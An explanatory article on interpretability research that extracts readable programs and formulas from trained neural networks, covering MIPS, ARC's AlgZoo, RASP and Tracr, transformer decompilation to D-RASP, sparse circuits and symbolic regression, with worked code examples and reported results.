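An automaton's states are only labels, so to add up a list of numbers it would need a separate state for every possible total, whereas a program can cover them all with `total = total + x`. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that looks for variables like `total` in a network's hidden state and writes the result as Python code, without a person inspecting the network.

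MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. It ranks about 75 million possible sizes, with shallow networks first. The sizes differ in the length of the hidden state and in the width and depth of each of the functions f and g. At each size, MIPS trains five networks from different random starts. It moves up the ranking until a network gets a whole batch of 65,536 test examples right, then searches back down for the smallest size that works. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed a hidden state of just one number. To output the number that occurred k steps ago, the smallest network had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, just enough to store the latest input and the k before it.

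Even a very small network can be hard to read, because training may mix its variables together. If a network stores a + b and a − b in place of a and b, its later weights can undo the mixing, and its outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to put the network into a standard form. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next calculation more stable. Then it changes coordinates so that the hidden numbers influence one another as little as possible from one step to the next (the Jordan normal form of linear algebra). Two further transformations simplify the input weights and the biases, and finally MIPS rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer. The effect is clear in two programs for the sum of the last five numbers:

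```
Without normalisation               With normalisation
next_a = -b + c + 190               next_a = x
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480    next_b = a
next_c = b - e + 8                  next_c = b
next_d = -b + e - x + 472           next_d = c
next_e = a + b - e - 187            next_e = d
y = -d + 483                        y = a + b + c + d + e
```

The output y uses the updated variables. The program on the right keeps the last five inputs and adds them up. Few readers would guess that the program on the left computes the same sum.

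Next, MIPS checks whether the hidden states represent integers or bits. Integers appear as points on a regular grid, or lattice. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5·k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The integer 3 is missing only because the data never produced it. With several hidden numbers, the grid may be slanted, and MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of its cells. Because real hidden states are noisy, MIPS treats small remainders as zero, tries many thresholds and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data.

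When the number of hidden-state clusters is a power of two, MIPS treats each cluster as a combination of bits. The combination for each cluster isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

MIPS can now write f and g as lookup tables of bits or integers, and it looks for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always list the input combinations that give 1, and it also tries formulas that depend only on how many inputs are 1. For integers, it fits a linear formula and rounds the coefficients. If that fails, it uses symbolic regression, trying every formula of up to six symbols. It then inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the sequence.

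### Binary addition

One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers, given one pair of digits at a time from the right. The hidden states of the trained network formed four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, a and b. With four clusters and four possible pairs of input digits c and d, the lookup table has 16 rows. The previous value of a turns out to make no difference, and the rest depends only on how many of b, c and d are 1:

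| b + c + d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS turned the table into two formulas and returned a as the output (`^` is exclusive or):

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The program adds the way children learn to at school, where a is the digit to write down and b is the carry. To add 3 and 1, it reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It writes 0 and carries 1, does the same for the second pair, then writes 1, which gives binary 100, or 4. MIPS produced this program without examples of human code. The program names its variables only by letters, so a reader still has to recognise b as the carry.

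Michaud and colleagues also translated the program into Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly. They had to write the annotations for the proof by hand. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers, but a proof could in principle cover programs with far too many inputs to test. The proof would apply to the network only if the network and the program were known to agree on every input.

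### What MIPS solved

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a program that was 100% accurate on each. Michaud and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, giving it an example input list with its output list and three attempts per task. It solved 30 tasks but failed 13 that MIPS had solved, and the researchers argued that the two approaches complemented each other. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't show how current language models would perform.

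The benchmark favoured MIPS in some respects. It left out every task that the recurrent networks had failed to learn perfectly, and it contained groups of near-identical tasks, such as the sums of the last two to seven numbers. The published version, *Opening the AI Black Box*, lists which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, and the success rates differ greatly:

| Kind of formula needed | Tasks | Solved |
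|---|---|---|
| Linear formula over integers | 18 | 17 |
| Formula over bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formula over integers | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

MIPS often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed to extract programs for the largest and smallest number seen so far. Michaud and colleagues trace the failures mainly to hidden states that were not cleanly discrete. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no short formula fitted it exactly, even where a person could see the intended pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent.

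Some of the successful programs are also hard to read. The program for a running total starts with `a = 884`, subtracts each input from `a`, and outputs `884 − a`. The program for "both bits are 1" could have been `c and d`, but it keeps two variables and updates one of them with a formula of six clauses. These oddities may well reflect how the networks stored their states. If so, a tidier program would be less faithful to the networks' mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues scored the programs only on accuracy, so their results don't show whether the oddities came from the networks.

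As next steps, they proposed handling continuous variables, larger networks and transformers (the type of network behind current language models). Work on transformers has since produced programs too, including the Python functions that Hayes and colleagues used to imitate attention heads.

### AlgZoo: tiny networks that remain unexplained

MIPS selects the networks it analyzes and simplifies them as far as it can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied how well people can explain small networks without that advantage. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that each perform a simple task and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). The family ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that read a list of real numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

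| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a version with hand-set weights that is always right:

```
a = relu(x0)
b = relu(-x0)
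c = relu(x1 - a + b)
d = relu(a - b - x1)
scores = (c - d, d - c)
```

Since a − b is always x0, the scores come to x1 − x0 and x0 − x1, and the smaller number gets the higher score. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. ARC calculated from the weights alone that it should fail about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC defines an explanation as a calculation like this one, which estimates the network's accuracy from its structure without running it on examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways. It compares their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation, and it uses "surprise accounting", which adds up the bits of unexplained coincidence the explanation relies on. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that could have gone either way adds one bit, and two numbers agreeing to one part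 in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total for the explanation of the 10-parameter network is about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no more than the amount of optimisation, also measured in bits, that went into selecting the network, and believes that 40 plausibly meets this standard.

ARC checked the 10-parameter network by going through each of its linear pieces, much as the exact decision trees do for ReLU networks. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method was already unsatisfactory for the 32-parameter network, where ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and it was infeasible for the 432-parameter network.

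There ARC looked for meaningful quantities among the 16 hidden units instead, and found some. Two of the units approximately carry out this program at each step:

```
old_max = old_max + rise
rise    = relu(x - old_max)
```

On the inputs 3, 1 and 5, `rise` takes the values 3, 0 and 2. The two variables always add up to the largest number so far (or 0 if all are negative). Three more units each compute how far a maximum exceeds the latest input. One uses the largest number so far, and the other two use maxima that each leave out one of the recent inputs. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate.

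Most of the trained network's other 11 hidden units have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the units to those of the handmade network. The approximations also introduce errors that matter more as the units become more complex. ARC therefore could not use its partial understanding to adequately estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy.

A short program that finds the second-largest number in a list is easy to write, and it would have 95.3% fidelity to this network. ARC's standard is much stricter than the fidelity Craven required of his trees. This is partly why a network with 432 parameters can count as unexplained even though TREPAN produced trees for networks with thousands. An auditor could reasonably accept less than ARC does. But ARC points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and argues that fully understanding such models will require understanding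 networks like these first.

ARC no longer expects people to be able to read the explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes writing them in a formal language so that an algorithm can use them to estimate how the network behaves. They might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC has also launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimation algorithms for networks with random weights. ARC intends to use this approach to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions hold at once, random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to measure the risk, while an algorithm that could use this structure would need about three million.

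## Extracting programs from transformers

The methods for recurrent networks look for a program in the hidden state. A transformer instead keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text and updates each list using information from other positions. A program extracted from a transformer therefore has to specify how information moves between positions as well as what computation to perform at each one.

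### How a transformer computes

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. At each position it adds two learned lists of numbers, one for the token and one for the position. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice:

```
x = x + attention(x)    # bring in information from other positions
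x = x + mlp(x)          # process the information at each position
```

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head scores the other positions by multiplying the query at i with each of their keys, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by these shares. When one share is close to 1, the head in effect copies information from that position.

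The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible output token.

All heads and MLPs add their outputs to the same list of numbers, so each number usually mixes contributions from several components. This makes it hard to match anything in a trained transformer to a variable in a program.

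### RASP and Tracr

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, set out the correspondence:

- `select` plays the part of the comparison between queries and keys. It takes a list of each and a yes-or-no condition, and returns a table of which positions each position draws on.
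- `aggregate` plays the part of the weighted average. It takes such a table and averages the selected values.
- Element-wise operations play the part of the MLP. They compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

A program starts with the tokens and their indices, which count from 0. Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
mirror = select(indices, length - 1 - indices, ==)
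output = aggregate(mirror, tokens)
```

On the string `abc`, position 0 selects index 2 and receives `c`, position 1 receives `b`, and position 2 receives `a`. The same two lines work for a string of any length.

A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but a trained transformer may solve it differently. Weiss and colleagues compared RASP programs with trained transformers on several tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the attention patterns were similar to varying degrees and matched only partially for reversal.

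Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes the conditions in attention matrices and the element-wise functions in lookup tables. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) says that RASP and Tracr together map human-written programs to transformers, which is the reverse of extraction. Compilation is useful for testing extraction methods because the correct program is known in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two existing collections, one of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) gives an algorithm that generates random RASP programs, so researchers can create as many test cases as they want.

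Compiled transformers are easier to read than trained ones. Their heads make all-or-nothing selections, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream. They also often have more layers than their programs require. So a method that recovers programs from compiled transformers may fail on a network that learned its weights from data.

### Transformers that convert directly into code

Friedman and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed variables by training transformers that cannot mix them, which they call Transformer Programs. Each head or MLP appends its output to the residual stream as a new named variable instead of adding it to the existing numbers. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It uses a table that pairs each query value with one key value, and it copies the value variable from the nearest matching position. Other heads count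 matches, and MLPs act as lookup tables.

Training normally adjusts a network in small steps, which is impossible when a head must read either one variable or another. During training, the network therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options, and a setting called the temperature is gradually lowered until almost all the weight is on one option. A fixed procedure then converts the finished network into Python code.

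One of the tasks used strings such as `a1b2b2a`, where the network had to output the number that followed `a` earlier. The extracted program solves it with two heads. At each position, the first head stores the previous token. The second head finds a position where the stored token equals the current letter and copies the number at that position. Interpretability researchers call this combination an induction head and had already found it in ordinary transformers.

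The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven standard tasks, such as sorting and checking brackets. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. The code sometimes differed from what a programmer would write. One sorting program had about 300 lines and used a variety of heuristics. One of its heads attended to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling the later ones.

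The restrictions lowered accuracy on most of these tasks, and the loss grew with input length and vocabulary size. In the hardest setting, standard transformers were ahead by more than 50%. The restricted network did better than the standard one, however, at labelling names of people, places and organisations in news text, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 76.1 against 70.5. Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the training procedure, because they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks that training failed to solve.

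*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) found that the usual scores overstated how well these programs performed. On adding two numbers of at most two digits each, the best program from the initial training runs got 75% of the output tokens right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. On ranking symbols by frequency, the figures were 83% and 16%. Changing the training examples and other settings raised the share of correct complete answers on addition to 76%.

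Accuracy can fall sharply when the mixtures become definite choices. Partway through one training run on addition, the network got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2% right.

Reading the code helped Lee and colleagues find a bug. One program had to output how often each symbol occurs in the input. It scored 100% on the test sample, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, it returned 6 at every position. The code showed that it counted to seven correctly but had no output label for 7, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues also checked all 335,922 possible inputs on a second network of the same design and found 42 errors, about one in 8,000. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then made no errors.

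The programs for ranking symbols by frequency were much harder to understand. Each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. On one input, a program gave 4 as the second answer instead of 3, and Lee and colleagues traced the error to a single count. The count was correct, but the program subtracted 8.6 from the score for 3 because of it and only 1.4 from the score for 4. They could explain individual mistakes this way, but they did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

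### Formulas instead of lookup tables

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to tasks with continuous numbers. Every variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and small two-input MLPs do the arithmetic.

The extraction treats the two kinds of component differently. For each head, it tests whether the head always copies from a fixed distance, such as one position back, or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, it uses symbolic regression on the recorded inputs and outputs. It then works backwards from the output and puts the pieces together. For a task that asks whether the last two bits differ, the extracted code amounts to this, where x is the current bit and p the previous one:

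```
v = 3.57*(p - 0.41)*(x - 0.41) - 0.61
y = -0.56*v + 0.17*x + 0.17*p
```

This multiplies out to almost exactly x + p − 2xp, which is exclusive or when x and p are bits. The original code is as explicit as the simplified formula, but few readers would recognise exclusive or in it.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. MIPS, the method for recurrent networks, had solved 21 of the same 24. MIPS solved a far smaller share of its own benchmark, so the choice of tasks favoured both methods. The Discrete Transformer's programs were only 67% accurate on division by 3 and 2% accurate on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field, but they also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent.

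Zhang and colleagues give up some expressive power to make the programs readable. Because each component handles only a few numbers at a time, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

They also showed that the program extracted from a network depends strongly on the network's design. Networks trained to output the larger of the last two numbers normally computed it with a formula in an MLP. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the networks learned an attention head that copied the larger number instead. The program from a restricted transformer is therefore poor evidence of how an ordinary one solves the same task. Craven made this objection to special training in the 1990s.

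### Training with most weights at zero

A milder restriction keeps the transformer's operations but removes most of its connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models, similar to GPT-2 (2019), in which training forces the vast majority of weights to be zero. Each unit therefore connects to only a few dozen others instead of thousands.

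The researchers gave these models simple tasks and deleted parts until they had the smallest circuit that could still do each one. In one task, a model trained on Python code had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two MLP units, one attention head and five of the numbers in the residual stream. One MLP unit detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. These steps correspond to an element-wise operation, a `select` and an `aggregate` in RASP, but people worked out this description themselves, without a program that generated code from the weights.

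*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the accompanying paper, found that circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A separate study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

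For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models can be more capable and have simpler circuits, but they are inefficient to train, and OpenAI states that ordinary models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy. OpenAI's sparse models were much smaller than the leading models of the time, and large parts of their computation remained unexplained.

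The researchers also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert the numbers in one model's residual stream into those in the other's. They aimed to keep predictions good even when a computation passed through some layers of each model. If this works well, researchers could study a circuit in the sparse model to learn something about a network that people actually use.

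### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers that have a standard design and were trained in the standard way. Extraction doesn't reduce the network's performance, but the program may not match the network. The method first rewrites the network as a very long program, then shortens that program.

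The target language is a variant of RASP called D-RASP. Its `aggregate` uses softmax, as a transformer does, and its `select` can use any table of numbers in place of a yes-or-no condition. To see how the rewriting works, consider a head in the first layer. The residual stream there is E·t + P·p, where t marks which token is present, p marks the position, and E and P hold the learned numbers for each. With the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, the score between positions i and j is

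```
(E·t_i + P·p_i)ᵀ QᵀK (E·t_j + P·p_j)
```

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of the token or position at i with the token or position at j. The term for two tokens contains the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A reader can look up how strongly a 7 attends to a 3, for instance, without knowing what any number in the residual stream means. The size of each term's matrix does not depend on how many numbers the residual stream contains. The same expansion continues through the later layers, with a separate variable for each path information can take.

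Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before each attention or MLP step, the transformer rescales the residual stream:

```
(x - mean(x)) / sqrt(variance(x) + ε) * γ + β
```

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The variance depends on everything in the residual stream at that position, so the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a constant factor, which makes the step linear and lets them absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function. In practice they require this condition to hold only approximately, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuned language models met it with little loss of performance.

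The exact program for one transformer with four layers and four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines. At each attention step, a variable can pass unchanged or go through any of the heads, which multiplies the number of variables by five. It can then bypass the MLP or go through it, which doubles the number. The two initial variables become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head compares variables in pairs, so the fourth layer alone needs about 16 million `select` lines.

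Huang and colleagues therefore prune the network before expanding it fully. They give each connection between components a gate that, when closed, replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. They optimise all the gates at once, penalising each open gate while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. They then split the surviving connections into separate routes, prune again, and in a final round remove individual terms from the attention scores.

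The last step makes the remaining lines easier to read. The method tries to replace each table with a simple one from a library of primitives, such as "same token", "previous position" or "every third position". It also tries to replace each MLP with a simple function, such as "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive works for a table, the method pushes the table's numbers towards zero and whole numbers. If none works for an MLP, a person has to inspect examples of its inputs and outputs.

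For the network with more than 16 million lines, whose task was to find the most frequent letter in a string, three lines remained. With clearer variable names, they are:

```
shares     = aggregate(token)      # how common each letter is so far
scores     = project(shares)       # use each share as that letter's score
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

A one-layer network trained on the same task had a full translation of 56 lines and was reduced to essentially the same program.

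### A program for copying a list

In another task, the network receives a list of distinct tokens and a separator, and has to write the list out again. From a two-layer network with one head per layer, the method extracted a program that uses only primitives. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
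a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

Here q is the query and k the key. The first two lines store the previous token at every position in a1. The next two find a position whose previous token equals the current token, and copy the token there into a2. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9:

| Current token | Position found | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The start of the list, by a special rule | 14 |
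| 14 | The one after 14 | 23 |
| 23 | The one after 23 | 6 |
| 6 | The one after 6 | 9 |
| 9 | The separator | End marker |

In the last row, no ordinary token gets a high score, and the bias shifts the output towards the end marker. The program is again an induction head, but it comes from a network whose design did not require named variables. Theorists had already proposed this algorithm for the task.

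The program works only if the tokens are distinct. If 14 occurred twice, the second `select` would match two positions and mix the tokens there. Huang and colleagues found programs that match the last two tokens instead, for lists in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbours do not. They extracted one program from a network partway through training and another from the same network later. The first matched the two tokens separately and added the scores, while the second used an MLP to combine the current token and the two before it into a single variable. The network was nearly perfect at both stages, so its accuracy did not reveal the change in mechanism.

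Researchers have found induction heads in real language models too. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short RASP program, but suggest that it might contain such programs for particular tasks. Hayes and colleagues' Python functions cover less of the computation in such models, since they imitate only each head's attention pattern. The median overlap between the functions' patterns and the real ones was at most 70%.

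### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2, with one, two or four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. This measures length generalisation, the ability to perform a task correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs of all lengths up to 150. For an input to count, the two had to agree at every position where the network had to produce an output. (Whether 90% is enough depends on what people want to use the program for.)

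| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks that failed were binary addition, copying lists with repeated tokens, and parity (determining whether the number of 1s is even).

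Some of the successful programs are elegant. One uses four lines to track brackets nested up to four deep. It first computes what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share represents one token, which lets the program work out the nesting depth from the shares. The program allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the share of the start marker. The researchers inferred this rule from sample inputs and outputs of the program's element-wise operation, for which the library had no primitive.

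The line counts can make programs look simpler than they are. Across the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` tables and 19% of the MLPs. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one of them contains a table of more than 22,000 entries, with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. A person can see from a picture of the table that it has high values for numbers slightly larger than the current one, but an auditor would still have to check that no entry breaks this pattern.

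Adding primitives can also lower the match. The average hardly changed, ending at about 95%, but the match fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program and from 92% to 80% for a program that finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. The more readable versions of these two programs would have failed the 90% test.

### Why decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to a weakness of the method. An earlier theoretical conjecture was that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. On this view, a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, with no short program to find.

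Several of their results support this. For the algorithmic tasks, they compared networks of different designs and at different stages of training, and could decompile exactly those with at least 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. They also pruned the networks that had failed while keeping the original layer normalisation. Most still needed a large share of their connections, so replacing layer normalisation with a constant factor was not the only obstacle.

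A further experiment examined six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest ones. A program for such a network has to reproduce its errors on long inputs, which may be much messier than its correct answers on short ones. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled, so the original test had missed compact programs for the inputs these networks handled well. The other three still failed, with a match close to zero once the normalisation was linear.

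The formal languages provide the clearest evidence that the method is too narrow. It failed for five languages on which the networks were 100% accurate at every length tested, each time because of the linear version of layer normalisation. One of the five was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. There is no obvious reason why depth three should require a more complicated algorithm, so that network had probably come to use layer normalisation in its computation.

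Another of the five consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A programmer could test for this with one line of Python, `s.rstrip("2").endswith("0")`, but C-RASP, a language equivalent to a restricted form of D-RASP, cannot express the task. Huang and colleagues note that theory therefore predicts the failure.

The link between generalisation and decompilation was also weaker when ten networks were trained per task from different random starts. On the interleaved strings, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On copying lists without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

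Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a short program when the assumption about layer normalisation fails. They describe this as uncommon, but it happened in 5 of 14 cases among the formal languages. A failed decompilation therefore gives an auditor reason to suspect that a network has no readable algorithm, but does not prove it.

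## Replacing network layers with formulas

Researchers can also fit a formula to the inputs and outputs of a single component of a trained network and run it in the component's place. This produces a hybrid model, in which formulas or code perform some of the computation and the rest of the network is unchanged. For example, Hayes and colleagues replaced some attention heads in language models with Python functions.

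### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form of formula, such as y = a·x + b, and fits only the numbers a and b. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. MIPS tried every short formula, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so researchers usually use an evolutionary search instead.

The search treats each formula as a tree. The tree for `x * (y + 2)` has the multiplication at the top, with `x` on one branch and the addition on the other, and the addition branches into `y` and `2`. That makes five nodes, and the number of nodes measures the formula's complexity. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how a program called PySR runs the search:

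1. It starts with several separate populations of formulas.
2. It draws a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compares them on a measure that rewards both low error and low complexity. The better one usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and alters the copy. It may change, add or remove a node, or swap branches with another formula. Changing the `+` in the example to `*` gives `x * (y * 2)`.
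4. After a round of such contests, it simplifies formulas, for instance from `x + x + x` to `3 * x`, and adjusts their constants.
5. From time to time it moves formulas between populations.

PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Longer formulas on this list have lower errors, so it needs a rule for when extra length stops being worthwhile. It gives each formula the score

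```
score = ln(previous_error / error) / (complexity - previous_complexity)
```

where "previous" refers to the next simpler formula on the list, and it recommends the formula with the highest score. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the target was an inverse-square force between two particles. Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between them, r is the total distance and m₂ is the mass of one particle:

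| Complexity | Formula, leaving out constant factors and offsets | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂·Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂·(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂·(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR recommended the formula of complexity 18, which has the correct form. That formula only narrowly beat a cruder one with twice the error, so PySR's selection rule is a useful guide but can easily pick the wrong formula.

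### Force laws from networks built in parts

An evolutionary search also slows down exponentially as the number of variables grows. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided much of this slowdown by choosing a network with separate parts. Suppose the correct formula applies a function g to each of 100 objects, adds up the results and applies a function f to the sum. If there are a billion candidates for each function, a direct search must consider 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has learned f and g in different parts, researchers can record each part's inputs and outputs and fit a formula to each part separately, which leaves two billion candidates.

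Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which treat each particle in a physical system as a node. An MLP called the edge model takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers called the message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another MLP, the node model, uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. In Newtonian mechanics, the sum of the forces on a particle likewise determines its acceleration, but the training does not require the messages to be forces.

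The researchers trained these networks on simulations of four or eight particles with known force laws. When each message had 100 numbers, the numbers that varied most had almost no linear relationship to the true forces, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at most 0.04. When each message had only one number per spatial dimension, R² was about 0.95 or higher for all eight systems in the comparison. The node model has to turn a sum of messages into a sum of forces, so messages with no extra numbers can only be the true forces after some rotation or stretching.

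For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, symbolic regression on the edge model gave

```
message = (0.021*dx*m2 - 0.077*dy*m2) / r**3
```

The r³ in the denominator is correct, because dx/r gives the direction of the force and the remaining 1/r² gives its strength. But gravitational force depends on both masses, and the formula omits the mass of the receiving particle. Tan and colleagues found the same omission when they repeated the experiment. They point out that the edge model can just as well compute accelerations, from which that mass cancels out. The formula may therefore describe the network correctly even though it differs from the force law in the simulation.

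Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula, predicting how dense the matter is around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. They extracted a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of the clumps and tested the results on those:

| | Error on the training data | Error on the densest clumps |
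|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data and much more accurate on unfamiliar data. This is good for astronomy, but someone who used the formula to predict how the network behaves on dense clumps would have missed the network's largest errors. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the formula's constants to the data after extraction, which improves accuracy but means the constants no longer come from the network.

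### Accurate orbits without a force law

A network can predict well even when symbolic regression can't recover the correct formula from it. Tan and colleagues trained several versions of the graph network on four kinds of force. A version with 100-number messages predicted accelerations about as well as one whose messages they gradually cut to two numbers during training. Symbolic regression recovered the correct form for all eight message components they examined in the reduced version, but for only four of eight in the 100-number version.

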